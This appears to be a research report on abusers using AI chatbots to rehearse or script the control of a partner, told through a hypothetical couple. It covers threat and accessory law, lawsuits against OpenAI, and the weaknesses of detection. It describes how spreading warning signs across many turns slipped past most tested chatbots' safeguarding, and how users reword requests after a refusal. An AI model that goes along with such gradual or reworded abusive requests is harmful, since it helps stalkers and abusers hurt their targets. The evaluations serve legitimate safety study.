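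NYU proposes that anyone judging an answer ask, "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" The question works equally well for fiction if it includes what happens to other people. The novelist can publish her chapter with little effect, but if Colin posts the letter from his story, Ruth may lose her job.

In a roleplay, the chatbot can change the direction of the story without ending it. When Colin repeats his threat at the sister's door, the chatbot could set the next scene an hour later in the kitchen, where Ruth is telling her sister that she is frightened. A novelist might find that scene useful, but a man rehearsing would lose his opponent and have to read about the effect of what he had just typed.

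Making the simulated Ruth more defiant might discourage Colin, but it would be riskier because it would also give him a more realistic opponent to practise on. If he keeps returning to the door, the chatbot can step out of the story and ask whether he is thinking of going there. Someone who is only writing may be briefly irritated but can say so and carry on, though Colin could give the same answer and be lying.

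None of the tests described here tried these responses on people who might abuse a partner, so their effect is unknown. The responses also depend on how much of the user's history is available to the chatbot. If Colin plays the scene five times in one conversation, the chatbot has reason to ask him about it, but if he starts a new chat each night and the company does not monitor across conversations, the repetition will go unnoticed.

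## The law on fantasies, threats and assistance

Suppose Colin repeatedly describes hurting Ruth to a chatbot, using her real name, but never contacts her. He has probably not committed a crime in the United States. This is less certain in England, where the law restricts more kinds of writing. American courts ruled on violent writing about real women long before chatbots existed, and three of their decisions help distinguish fantasy from crime. All three concerned messages between people, so they apply to chatbots only by analogy. Claims against chatbot companies are newer, and what is known about them comes mostly from legal analysis and the two sides' arguments.

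### Stories about a classmate

Abraham Jacob Alkhabaz, a University of Michigan student known as Jake Baker, posted stories about the rape, torture and murder of women and girls to an internet newsgroup. In January 1995 he named the victim in one story after a classmate. He also exchanged private emails with someone in Ontario who called himself Arthur Gonda about abducting and hurting girls. Baker spent about a month in custody, until a psychological evaluation concluded that he was not dangerous.

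Prosecutors charged Baker under a federal law against sending threats to kidnap or injure someone across state or national borders. Their original complaint quoted the story, but the final indictment relied on the emails. In *United States v. Alkhabaz* (1997), two of three Sixth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal of the case. They held that a message is a threat only if a reasonable person would take it as both a serious statement of intent to cause bodily harm and an attempt to achieve something through intimidation. The majority found that Baker and Gonda wrote the emails "to foster a friendship based on shared sexual fantasies", not to intimidate each other. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the emails.

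Judge Krupansky, who dissented in the Sixth Circuit, pointed out that the law forbids "any threat" and does not mention the sender's purpose. He also thought Baker had met the majority's test, because a man who publishes such a story can foresee that the woman will hear about it and be frightened. She did hear about it, and university staff recommended counselling. A search had also turned up a second story with her name and correct address. Krupansky's argument is persuasive about the published story but weaker about the emails, which Baker had not made public.

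Putting a threat into a creative work does not make it lawful. The same court later upheld the conviction of a man who had threatened a judge in a song before a custody hearing, according to Justia's *United States v. Jeffries* (2012). He addressed the song to the judge, posted a video of it on YouTube and shared it with the media.

### A police officer's chats about women he knew

Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, spent his nights telling strangers on a fetish website how he would kidnap, rape, kill and eat women he knew. He sent them photographs of his wife, her colleagues and his friends. In 2012 his wife found the chats, moved out with their baby and went to the federal authorities. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. In *United States v. Gilberto Valle* (2015), the Second Circuit upheld the judge's decision by two votes to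 one.

Investigators had classed Valle's chats with 21 people as "fantasy" and his chats with three others as "real". An FBI agent testified that the "real" chats contained the dates, names and activities someone would use in an actual crime. The judges found the same kinds of details in the "fantasy" chats, along with haggling over prices and claims to have watched the women. One evening Valle discussed kidnapping the same woman in a "real" chat and, an hour later, in a "fantasy" one. He had also supposedly agreed to abduct three women on the same day, in New York, in Ohio and in either India or Pakistan.

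The majority wrote that fantasising about a crime is not criminal, "even a crime of violence against a real person whom you know". They accepted that such fantasies contribute to a culture that demeans women, but said that federal criminal law is not meant to address every harm. They also held that a conspiracy needs at least two people who genuinely agree, and that prosecutors had not proved that any of Valle's correspondents meant what they wrote.

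Judge Straub, who dissented, thought the majority had taken over the jury's job. He concentrated on one target, a college friend in Maryland. Valle wrote a "blueprint" for abducting her, searched online for how to kidnap someone, told her he had driven past her office, and had lunch with her. He then reported back to the man who was supposed to help him. The majority saw the lunch, which Valle's wife and baby also attended, as an ordinary visit, and said the searches showed interest but did not prove intent. Straub called this reasoning about the searches circular because it assumed that Valle was fantasising.

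Twelve jurors and one judge were prepared to find a real plan in these chats, but three other judges thought no reasonable jury could. They all had far more information about the defendant than a chatbot has about its user, including testimony from his wife and several of the other women.

### Messages to a stranger

From 2014 to 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a Colorado musician he had never met. Each time she blocked him, he opened a new account. Some messages were affectionate ("Good morning sweetheart"), some suggested he was watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. A jury convicted him of stalking, and he received 54 months in prison, according to U.S. Courts. The state courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening.

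The Supreme Court overturned this result by seven votes to two in June 2023 (Howe, *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*). Justice Kagan's majority opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) requires the state to prove that the speaker had some understanding that his words were threatening. Proof of recklessness is enough, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view his words as threatening violence. Kagan reasoned that without this rule, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of misjudging how it would sound.

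Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the case was about stalking. In her view, prosecutors did not have to show that the messages were "true threats," because punishing repeated, unwanted contact poses less risk to free speech than punishing a single remark. This approach suits stalking better, because a message like "Good morning sweetheart" is frightening only as part of a pattern. Justice Barrett, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented. She would have kept the reasonable-person test, because a threat can do the same damage whatever the speaker understood.

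### When the other party is a machine

A chatbot cannot genuinely agree to anything, so on the Second Circuit's reasoning a man who plans a kidnapping with one is not conspiring. If he had recruited a willing friend, their agreement could have been a crime even if they later dropped the plan. With a chatbot, prosecutors would need a different charge, such as attempt, which requires proof that he took a substantial step towards the kidnapping.

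A chatbot also cannot be intimidated, so under the Sixth Circuit's test, the threat Colin types to a simulated Ruth is not a threat in law, although it could become one when he sends it to her. Darren Zhou's plea deal does not contradict this, because the evidence against him went beyond his chats. The case would be harder if Colin published a simulated Ruth for strangers to abuse, because he could foresee that the real Ruth might find out. Krupansky made this argument about the story.

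Private chats are likely to matter more as evidence than as crimes. After Counterman, prosecutors in a threat case have to prove what the speaker understood, and a rehearsal could be unusually strong evidence of that. If Colin reworded a threat until the simulated Ruth sounded terrified and then sent it, he could hardly claim he had not seen the risk. A chatbot's warning that the message might scare her would also help prosecutors. But if a sycophantic chatbot had called the message loving, his lawyer could argue that he believed the chatbot.

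A detailed plan would be weaker evidence if a chatbot had written it, because a chatbot can turn one sentence into several pages. Straub gave weight to the blueprint partly because Valle had made it himself. The facts the user supplied would be more revealing. Valle withheld his friend's address and surname from his correspondent, which the majority took as a sign of fantasy. That sign would be missing if a user gave a chatbot his target's real address and working hours.

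### What English law could do about the user

A man who uses a chatbot to stalk, harass or control someone in England commits the same offence as a man who does it without one. McGlynn and colleagues call him the principal, the person who carries out the crime. His victim could also sue him for harassment, defamation or misuse of her private information, if she can identify him and afford the case. But these laws depend largely on what he does to her. Colin does not contact Ruth when he rehearses in private, and the rehearsal cannot alarm her while she does not know about it.

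Other English offences concern the words themselves, and McGlynn and colleagues examine whether they could cover roleplay that consists only of text.

| Offence | What it covers | Private roleplay with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a communication with intent to cause distress or anxiety | Indecent or grossly offensive messages to a specific recipient | Unlikely to count, because the user is not trying to distress anyone who will receive it |
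| Publishing obscene matter (Obscene Publications Act 1959) | Material that tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers, sent to at least one other person | Doubtful, because a chatbot is not a person |
| Improper use of a public communications network (Communications Act 2003, section 127) | Obscene, indecent, menacing or grossly offensive messages, even if nobody receives them | Probably counts if the content is obscene and the user knows how others would regard it |

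Someone who creates a persona for rape scenes and shares it with other users may well be publishing obscene matter. Private chats are a harder case because the recipient is the company, which is legally a person but has no mind to corrupt. McGlynn and colleagues suggest that a court might instead treat the chatbot as the corrupted party, since users' prompts can retrain it. This would extend the law considerably, and they concede that it would need determined prosecutors and an innovative court. Section 127 fits better because it does not require a human reader, but they think prosecutions under it are also unlikely because police have other priorities and know little about such roleplay.

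A defendant could argue that a prosecution violated his freedom of expression. In *Perrin v UK*, the European Court of Human Rights rejected that argument from a man who had published obscene material, although the acts it showed were legal. McGlynn and colleagues infer that scenes of illegal acts would receive even less protection. But the court took into account that anyone could see Perrin's material on a free preview page, so the case is a weak guide to how the court would treat a private chat.

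The obscenity offence and section 127 both fit sexual fantasy better than rehearsal. A man who acts out a rape with an invented character might be breaking the law, while Colin's threat to stop paying for Ruth's car is not obscene. It might be "menacing" under section 127, but it is unclear whether a message can be menacing when only a machine receives it. McGlynn and colleagues want an urgent review of the criminal law on simulated rape, incest and child sexual abuse. A review may be justified, but new offences limited to those scenes would not cover a rehearsal like Colin's.

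Data protection law fits Ruth's situation more closely. According to McGlynn and colleagues, using a real person's likeness for an abusive persona without her consent could be unlawful processing of her personal data. To rely on this, she would first have to learn that the persona existed.

### Whether the company is an accessory

English law can also punish an accessory, someone who helps or encourages another person's crime. If a chatbot gave a stalker personal guidance and praise, its maker could not escape liability by showing that the stalker would have committed the crime anyway or could have found the same help elsewhere. But the company's state of mind would be an obstacle to convicting it, because the Supreme Court held in *Jogee* that an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know or intend its essential elements.

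A court could infer that intention if somebody built and advertised a chatbot for stalkers. It would be much harder to do so for a general-purpose assistant, but McGlynn and colleagues set out a possible route. Suppose a company learns that many people are using its chatbot for advice on stalking, and does nothing:

1. Someone who creates a danger has a duty to take reasonable steps against it, and failing in a legal duty to intervene can count as assistance.
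2. A court can find that a person intended a result if he foresaw it as virtually certain.
3. The company need only have known what type of crime its users would commit, not who the victims would be.

Each step has support in earlier cases, but no court appears to have combined them in a case against a chatbot company. Prosecutors would also have to satisfy the "identification doctrine", under which a company generally has a guilty mind only if one identifiable person had it and was senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will". This may be easier to prove in a small firm whose founder knows everything than in a large one where an engineer knows about the stalking advice but the executives do not. Prosecutors cannot add together what several employees knew, or convict the company for a careless culture. Their task would be easier if the chief executive had discussed the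 problem in public.

Treating the chatbot as an employee would not make the company liable for the relevant offences, because they require a guilty mind and a chatbot has none to attribute to the company.

An accessory is guilty only if the main crime takes place, but three other English offences cover encouraging or assisting a crime even if it never happens. The most serious applies to people who intend to encourage or assist, such as the makers of a chatbot designed for stalkers. Without that intent, prosecutors would have to prove that the company acted unreasonably and that it believed, rather than merely suspected, that a user would commit the crime and that its chatbot would help. McGlynn and colleagues think these offences are most likely to apply to a company that ignored documented cases, though prosecutors would again have to find a senior person who held the necessary beliefs.

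These rules also give companies a reason not to look for abuse. An executive who never asks how people use the chatbot is less likely to have the knowledge that would make the company guilty.

### Suing the company

Civil law is stricter about deliberate ignorance. A company can share liability for a user's civil wrong if it knowingly helped him as part of a common design, and the Supreme Court has confirmed that turning a blind eye can count as knowledge. But the company must also have intended the wrongful act, which makes such a claim difficult to bring against the maker of a general-purpose chatbot.

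Negligence does not require intention. The victim would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, even though she may never have used its product. English courts have not decided whether chatbot companies owe such a duty even to their users. A company could compare itself to a knife manufacturer, which owes no duty of care to someone a customer stabs. McGlynn and colleagues answer that selling knives through shops with safeguards is different from selling "extra sharp" ones anonymously on the dark web. They also cite a case in which a defendant was liable for leaving horses unattended in a busy street.

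Causation could be harder to prove than duty. In a negligence claim, unlike an accessory prosecution, the victim must show that the harm would not have happened without the chatbot. Nobody has yet shown that rehearsal makes abuse more likely in general, so it would be difficult to prove that it did in one man's case. Scripting leaves better evidence, because the victim can point to a document that the chatbot wrote. She may also have to prove that she has a recognised psychiatric illness, since distress alone may not be enough.

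A company cannot avoid liability simply because a computer acted automatically. The Court of Appeal held that British Gas could be liable for harassment over threatening letters that its computer system had apparently sent to a former customer by mistake. But British Gas sent those letters directly to the former customer, whereas a chatbot that drafts a letter for Colin gives the draft only to him.

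Jane Doe's suit against OpenAI in California will test several of these arguments under American law. It concerns clinical-looking reports that her former boyfriend sent to people she knew. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she alleges negligence, defective design, failure to warn and a breach of California's unfair competition law. The negligence claim concerns how carefully OpenAI behaved, while the design claim is that ChatGPT is an unsafe product. She says ChatGPT let the man produce authoritative-looking documents at a speed and volume he could not otherwise have managed, which bears directly on causation.

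Doe's strongest allegations concern what OpenAI knew. She says it deactivated the man's account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that a human team reviewed the account the next day and restored it. One conversation was titled "Violence list expansion", and others named people he was targeting. Doe also sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, and the company allegedly called it "extremely serious and troubling". If she can prove this, OpenAI could not easily say it had no reason to think anyone was in danger. OpenAI said in a public statement that it had continued to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress.

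Doe wants punitive damages and an order that would, among other things, stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style psychological analyses of identifiable people. Such an order would have blocked the reports about her. It could also stop ChatGPT from telling Colin that Ruth has a personality disorder, or telling Ruth that Colin does. Ruth would lose little if ChatGPT could still tell her that Colin's conduct was controlling.

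OpenAI has made fuller arguments in litigation over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and was under no obligation to give a warning that might have stopped him. The first argument would be weaker against Doe, who says she told OpenAI about the danger herself. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a widow's argument in response that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

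If courts treat ChatGPT's replies as protected speech, a victim of abuse may have to show that the replies fall within an exception. Incitement is one exception, but it requires an intention to produce imminent disorder, as Kagan wrote in Counterman, and a chatbot has no intentions. Sotomayor mentioned another in the same case, for speech integral to criminal conduct. Fake clinical reports written for a stalking campaign might fit that exception better than general encouragement would.

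The design claim would be harder to bring in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 seems to cover only physical products. The Act might apply to a chatbot inside a toy but not to one on a website. The European Union has updated its product liability law to include software, but the change came after Brexit and does not apply in the United Kingdom. The Law Commission is reviewing the 1987 Act.

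### How far the Online Safety Act reaches

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act covers some chatbots and not others, depending on how they work. It applies to search services and to "user-to-user" services, where people can encounter what other users have made or shared. Ofcom, the regulator, says that a platform is a user-to-user service if it lets people create chatbots, including ones that imitate real people, and offer them to others. Chatbots built into social media and chatbots that search the internet also seem to be covered. The Act is likely not to cover a chatbot that only talks privately to one user and does not search.

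If Colin shared a persona of Ruth on a platform like Character.AI, the Act would therefore regulate the persona's output. It might not cover a persona that he built and kept on a private service, even though that persona could be more useful to him for rehearsal.

Services covered by the Act must assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and the risk that someone will use the service to commit or facilitate certain priority offences. The second duty is more relevant to Ruth, who isn't a user, but neither the obscenity offence nor the section 127 offence is a priority offence. The Act's age checks for pornography do not apply to services that provide it only as text. The Act also gives victims no way to seek compensation. McGlynn and colleagues propose a new regulator that could hear individual complaints and award compensation.

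On 9 March 2026 Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have made it a crime to create or supply a chatbot "which produces" illegal content or content harmful to children. McGlynn and colleagues describe the law only up to that day, when the amendment was still a proposal. The amendment's focus on content was a weakness for adult targets, because a message that makes a woman feel guilty about seeing her friends may be part of coercive control but would rarely be illegal by itself.

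### An offence of dangerous deployment

McGlynn and colleagues propose a different crime, the dangerous deployment of an AI chatbot. It would apply to a company or person that released a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. They compare it to dangerous driving and selling unsafe food, where the law punishes people for creating a risk even if no one is hurt. Kidron's amendment, by contrast, appeared to apply only after a chatbot had produced the forbidden content.

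This offence is attractive mainly because it would shift attention from what an executive intended to what the company did. Prosecutors could ask whether the company had tested if its chatbot would help with stalking, and what it changed after the tests. xAI would have struggled to answer the first question, since McGlynn and colleagues found no sign in its published evaluations that it had tested Grok for this.

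Companies could reasonably object that "all reasonable steps" is unclear. The chatbots that Lyu and colleagues tested ranged from refusing nothing to refusing almost everything, and a court would have to decide where in that range a chatbot becomes criminally dangerous. The Second Circuit raised a similar concern in Valle's case when it reversed his conviction for misusing a police database, because the law was ambiguous and a broad reading could have made millions of ordinary computer users criminals. McGlynn and colleagues partly answer this objection by limiting their offence to four defined categories of content, which they consider clearer than those in Kidron's amendment.

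A vague offence would also encourage companies to make their chatbots refuse too many requests. A company could be prosecuted if its chatbot helped Colin, but not if it refused to help Ruth or a novelist. Parliament could reduce this risk by including good answers to victims in the definition of reasonable conduct.

Developers who release models for others to download and modify might take every sensible precaution and still have someone else remove the safeguards. The law would have to specify whether the original developer, the person who modified the model or the company running it had "deployed" the chatbot.

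The wording would also need to protect people outside the conversation. McGlynn and colleagues' summary of the offence gives the example of content that risks serious physical or psychological harm "to users", but Colin is the user and Ruth is the person he might harm.

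## Detecting preparation for abuse and deciding when to act

A chatbot company can close Colin's account or tell the police about him only if it notices what he is doing. Preparation for abuse is unusually hard to notice, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well any company detects it. The evidence comes from companies' accounts of their own policies, news reports, an unproven lawsuit, and research on police records and invented conversations.

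### Why a single message reveals so little

The simplest way to look for misuse is to check each message as it arrives. Suppose that over two weeks Colin asks how long the drive to Ruth's sister's town takes, how to word an apology, which of four friends Ruth would be most likely to confide in, and when the shops in that town close. Each question is harmless by itself, but someone who read all four and knew that Ruth had asked him to stay away would be worried. Coercive control is a pattern, and many of the acts that make it up are things couples do every day.

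*ConVAWG* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) criticises research on online abuse for mostly trying to recognise toxic sentences or posts. It points out that abuse by partners and stalkers develops over many messages, refers to places, people and events offline, and seldom consists of isolated toxic sentences.

Professionals who deal with domestic abuse also make the mistake of assessing incidents in isolation. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a Home Office analysis of official reviews of domestic killings. In six reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. In some cases the police had assessed only the incident just reported.

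Peart and her colleagues tested whether chatbots have this weakness too. With three mental health support workers, they wrote a 21-message conversation about everyday tasks and nine sets of five remarks suggesting depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. They put the five remarks either all in the last message or one in every fifth message. Two of the support workers judged how strongly a chatbot should respond by the end, and their judgments were almost the same for both arrangements.

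Scattering the remarks made a large difference to most of the chatbots. Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 responded strongly enough for the support workers in 26% to 59% of conversations when the remarks came together, but in only 3% to 6% when they were scattered. The share fell much less for Claude Opus 5, from 97% to 87%, and for Claude Sonnet 5, from 68% to 59%.

The users in this test were people at risk, not abusers, and the main figures combine all three kinds of problem. Peart and colleagues also tested the models with reasoning turned off and without the safety classifiers and memory that companies add to their products. On the other hand, 21 messages is short, and a stalker's remarks could be weeks apart.

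### Five possible signals

If one message isn't enough to detect preparation for abuse, a company has to look for changes and repetition across many messages. The table lists five signals it might use. Nobody has tested them on people preparing abuse, and a victim's messages could show all five.

| Signal | Why it might matter | Who else might show it |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps returning to one named person | He may be fixated on her | Anyone getting over a break-up; a victim recording what her partner does |
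| The user mentions a court order or a block | The target has refused contact, perhaps formally | A victim asking how her order works |
| The user moves from grievance to logistics | He may be planning | A victim working out when she can safely leave |
| The user rewords a request several times after a refusal | He may be determined to get it | A novelist, or a victim whose question the chatbot misread |
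| The target reports the user | She knows things that are not in the chat | An abuser who wants his victim's account closed |

The third signal becomes more useful if it includes whether the user wants to reach the other person or avoid them. Colin wants to know when Ruth will be alone so that he can reach her, while Ruth wants to know when Colin will be out so that she can avoid him. This would not always distinguish users like Colin from users like Ruth, because a father arranging to collect his children has to plan to meet their mother, whatever has happened between them.

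A block or a court order should be an especially strong warning, because the user can no longer plausibly claim that the target might welcome contact. Chatbots don't reliably treat it that way. In the tests described earlier, ChatGPT was more willing to write excuses for digital abuse when the woman had blocked the man, reported him or seen a lawyer than when she had simply said no.

Unlike the other signals, the target's report does not depend on what the user chooses to type. It is also the signal companies are least likely to receive, because Ruth may not know that Colin uses a chatbot, or which one. McGlynn and colleagues propose that the law should require companies to let users report incidents easily, but Ruth may not be a user, so the form would have to be open to people without an account.

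### Ways of looking

A message classifier is software that scores each message for signs of harm. It is fast and cheap to run, and should be good at detecting an explicit threat to kill, but it would not flag any of Colin's four questions.

A classifier that covers a whole conversation, or everything from one account, could detect that the four questions belong together. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a policy statement of 28 April, acknowledges that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. It says the company has improved ChatGPT's recognition of subtle signs in long conversations, but gives no measure of the improvement. This method reduces privacy because the company has to link months of each user's conversations, even though the great majority of users are not preparing for abuse.

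OpenAI also lists blocklists and hash-matching among its tools. Hash-matching recognises copies of files already identified as illegal, so it is valuable against images of child sexual abuse but can't detect a new message about Ruth.

Companies can study usage less intrusively by having software summarise conversations without personal details and group the summaries by subject. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. It could help show how often people rehearse arguments with a former partner. It could not protect Ruth, because it is designed to avoid identifying anyone. A system that discards very small groups to protect privacy might also miss a rare kind of abuse.

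The last method is human review. At OpenAI, trained staff look at a flagged conversation, its context and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or send the case for deeper investigation, which rates the risk against set criteria. Reviewers can weigh context that a classifier misses, but in this process they see only conversations that have already been flagged. They also have only the user's account of events, as the chatbot does.

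Some companies, as McGlynn and colleagues found, make no active search for violations at all.

### How accurately software recognises abuse in text

Most research on recognising partner abuse in text uses material very different from chatbot conversations. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of Computational Text Analysis Methods* found only 36 usable papers on partner violence, and 16 of them came from two projects using police records, one in New South Wales and one in Amsterdam.

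The New South Wales project produced one of the better results. *Automated Analysis of Domestic Violence Police Reports* (Karystianis, Adily and colleagues, 2019) describes rules for identifying types of abuse in officers' written accounts. On 100 test reports, 90.2% of the types of abuse the software identified were correct. But the software was searching text that already described abuse, because an officer had attended, decided that the event was domestic violence and written down what happened.

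Even basic facts can be hard to extract. Cook, Weir and Humphreys (2025), in *Improving police recorded crime data for domestic violence and abuse*, trained software on about 19,000 incidents from a British force to work out whether the people involved were current partners, former partners or relatives. To reduce errors, they let it leave uncertain cases unclassified. A company could do the same, but the unclassified cases might include men like Colin, whose messages look ordinary.

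Researchers can rarely get real conversations between abusers and victims, for good privacy reasons. Lyu, Tan and their colleagues therefore used a language model to write more than 6,000 dialogues in 200 scenarios, drawing on patterns from reviews of domestic killings, prosecutors' definitions and national crime statistics. They intend the dialogues to help train and test software that detects abuse as it escalates. In one test, software for identifying the relationship between the speakers got a weighted F1 score of 0.629 out of 1. F1 combines the share of answers that are right with the share of cases found.

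The dialogues are a sensible substitute, but software trained on them might learn to detect a language model's version of abuse, which may differ from real abuse. They also show an abuser writing to his victim, whereas Colin is writing to a chatbot. He has no need to threaten it and may sound sad and reasonable throughout.

Two other studies suggest where detection errors would occur. *Detecting Patterns of Intimate Partner Violence* warns that types of abuse often occur together, which can make it harder for software to label each case correctly. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) tested four commercial models on 475 posts about relationships and concluded that models may require stronger evidence to recognise men abused by women as victims. The study did not compare the models' judgements with those of experts, so it can show that the models treated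 men and women differently, but not which judgements were right.

Detection software can also score well but perform poorly. *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019), a survey of detection methods, explains that abuse is rare in most collections of text, so software can score well on some common measures mainly by classifying harmless material correctly. Preparation for abuse must be far rarer among chatbot users than abuse is in those collections.

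### What stalking risk tools could add

Professionals who assess stalkers have two sets of guidelines on what to look for, *Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management* (SAM) and the *Stalking Risk Profile*. According to *Forecasting Stalking Recidivism Using the Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management (SAM)*, an assessor using SAM rates 30 factors in three groups: the stalking, the stalker's background and state of mind, and anything in the victim's life that makes it harder for her to protect herself. The assessor then uses these ratings to form a judgement about the case.

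Colin's chats could contain a good deal about the first two groups, including how often he thinks about Ruth, whether he has been drinking, and whether he still believes she will come back. They would contain little about the third group beyond his guesses. SAM is also meant for a trained person with access to several sources of information, mainly to help manage a known stalker. A company that fed the 30 factors to a classifier would be using the list without the judgement it was written to support.

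British practitioners also use a checklist called DASH to identify high-risk victims of domestic abuse. Peart and colleagues explain that a case with 14 or more "yes" answers normally goes to a meeting of several agencies, though a practitioner can refer a case with fewer. That discretion matters because a man with few of the listed features can still be dangerous.

The criminologist Jane Monckton Smith offers a sequence instead of a list. In 2020 she set out eight stages that she had found in cases of men who killed their partners:

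1. The man has a history of stalking or abuse.
2. The new relationship becomes serious very quickly.
3. He controls his partner.
4. Something threatens his control, most often separation.
5. His behaviour escalates, perhaps into stalking or threats of suicide.
6. His thinking changes, and he turns to revenge or killing as a way out.
7. He plans.
8. He kills her.

The timeline suits detection better than a checklist does because it helps interpret changes over time. A chatbot might also have unusually good evidence of stages six and seven, which happen largely in the man's head. Darren Zhou's messages about his former girlfriend, which included a place, a weapon and a deadline, would belong at stage seven.

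The timeline's weakness is that Monckton Smith worked backwards from killings. Many controlling relationships end in a bitter separation, but hardly any end in murder. Without a comparison with men who stopped at stage four or five, the timeline can't show how likely a man at either stage is to go further. It is also little use where the danger is years of control rather than a killing.

Both approaches have another limitation for a chatbot company. Police and clinicians apply SAM to people who have already come to their attention, so a fair share of those they assess are stalkers. A chatbot company would be applying the same ideas to all its users.

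### Why most flags would be wrong

The calculation below estimates the difference this makes. Nobody knows the real figures, so it uses assumed ones, chosen to favor the classifier.

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly the number OpenAI has, and 1 in 100,000 of them is preparing to abuse someone. That is 12,000 people. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. If *p* is the share of users who are preparing abuse, *s* the share of those whom the classifier catches, and *f* the share of other users it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is:

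*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

With these numbers, the classifier flags 11,400 people who are preparing abuse and about 1.2 million who are not, so only 0.9% of its flags are correct. Suppose that a second stage, independent of the first, keeps 80% of the correct flags and 1% of the wrong ones.

| | Preparing abuse | Everyone else | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 12,000 | About 1.2 billion | |
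| After the first classifier | 11,400 | About 1.2 million | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | 9,120 | About 12,000 | 43% |

The second stage helps a lot, but most of the people still flagged are innocent, and 2,880 of those preparing abuse have gone undetected. If people did the second stage by hand and spent five minutes on each flag, the company would need about 2,500 full-time reviewers.

The result depends heavily on the two stages being independent, meaning that the second makes different mistakes from the first. The classifier might wrongly flag a frightened woman who writes furiously about her husband every night, and a hurried reviewer might then make the same mistake for the same reason. If the second stage kept 10% of the wrong flags instead of 1%, only 7% of the remaining flags would be correct.

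The share of users who are preparing abuse matters just as much. If it were 1 in 10,000, 88% of the flags left after the original second stage would be correct. Because the real share is unknown, no one can say how far a company should trust its own flags.

Detection can still be useful. A flag with a 1% chance of being right could justify a small, reversible change, such as more careful answers about finding people. A 43% chance could justify having someone read the conversation, but sending police to the homes of 12,000 innocent people a week would be indefensible. OpenAI seems to be moving towards graded responses. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company announced on 30 October that when recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT would become more cautious with information that someone could misuse. It would also be able to end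 a chat if the user seemed fixated on seriously harming another person, and the company might pause the account if that kept happening. OpenAI did not define the warning signs.

### The account in the Doe case

Jane Doe's lawsuit contains the most detailed public allegations about what happens after a chatbot company flags a user's account. She alleges that OpenAI suspended her former boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and that human reviewers restored it the next day. She also claims, according to Bloomberg Government, that OpenAI warned none of the people named in his chat logs.

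If this is right, the classifier worked and the human review failed. The category may have contributed, because a reviewer who asked whether the man was building a weapon capable of mass casualties could reasonably have decided he was not and restored the account without asking whether he was stalking someone. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the reviewers considered, and the company has not had to answer the allegation in court.

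Doe also reported him to OpenAI herself, and says the company neither followed up her report nor restricted his account. This failure is harder to excuse, because a report from a target is the kind of independent evidence that a second stage needs. With the same invented figures, the odds after a first flag are about 105 to 1 that the user is harmless. If someone preparing abuse were 200 times as likely as a wrongly flagged user to be the subject of such a report, the flag and the report together would raise the chance that the flag was right to about 66%. A company can combine the two only if the staff who receive reports can see that the reported person's account has already been flagged.

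### Police referrals after Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's rules on reporting users to the police became a public issue because of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February, OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, but that the company had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral. The Next Web (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that about a dozen employees had read the conversations, which described gun violence. Some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered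 only after the police had released the shooter's name.

OpenAI had made some of the changes described in the letter several months earlier, before the shooting. Mental health and behavioural experts had begun to help with difficult cases, and a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer an account. O'Leary wrote that under these rules the company would have referred the account. After the shooting, OpenAI also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive its automated systems are. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the province sued the company in September for failing to notify the authorities.

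The April policy statement keeps the looser criteria. OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September but published no breakdown by country or outcome, no figure for an earlier quarter, and no count of threats against particular people. Readers therefore cannot tell from the total whether the new rules led to more referrals or whether any referral protected a partner. OpenAI has promised a fuller report in early 2027.

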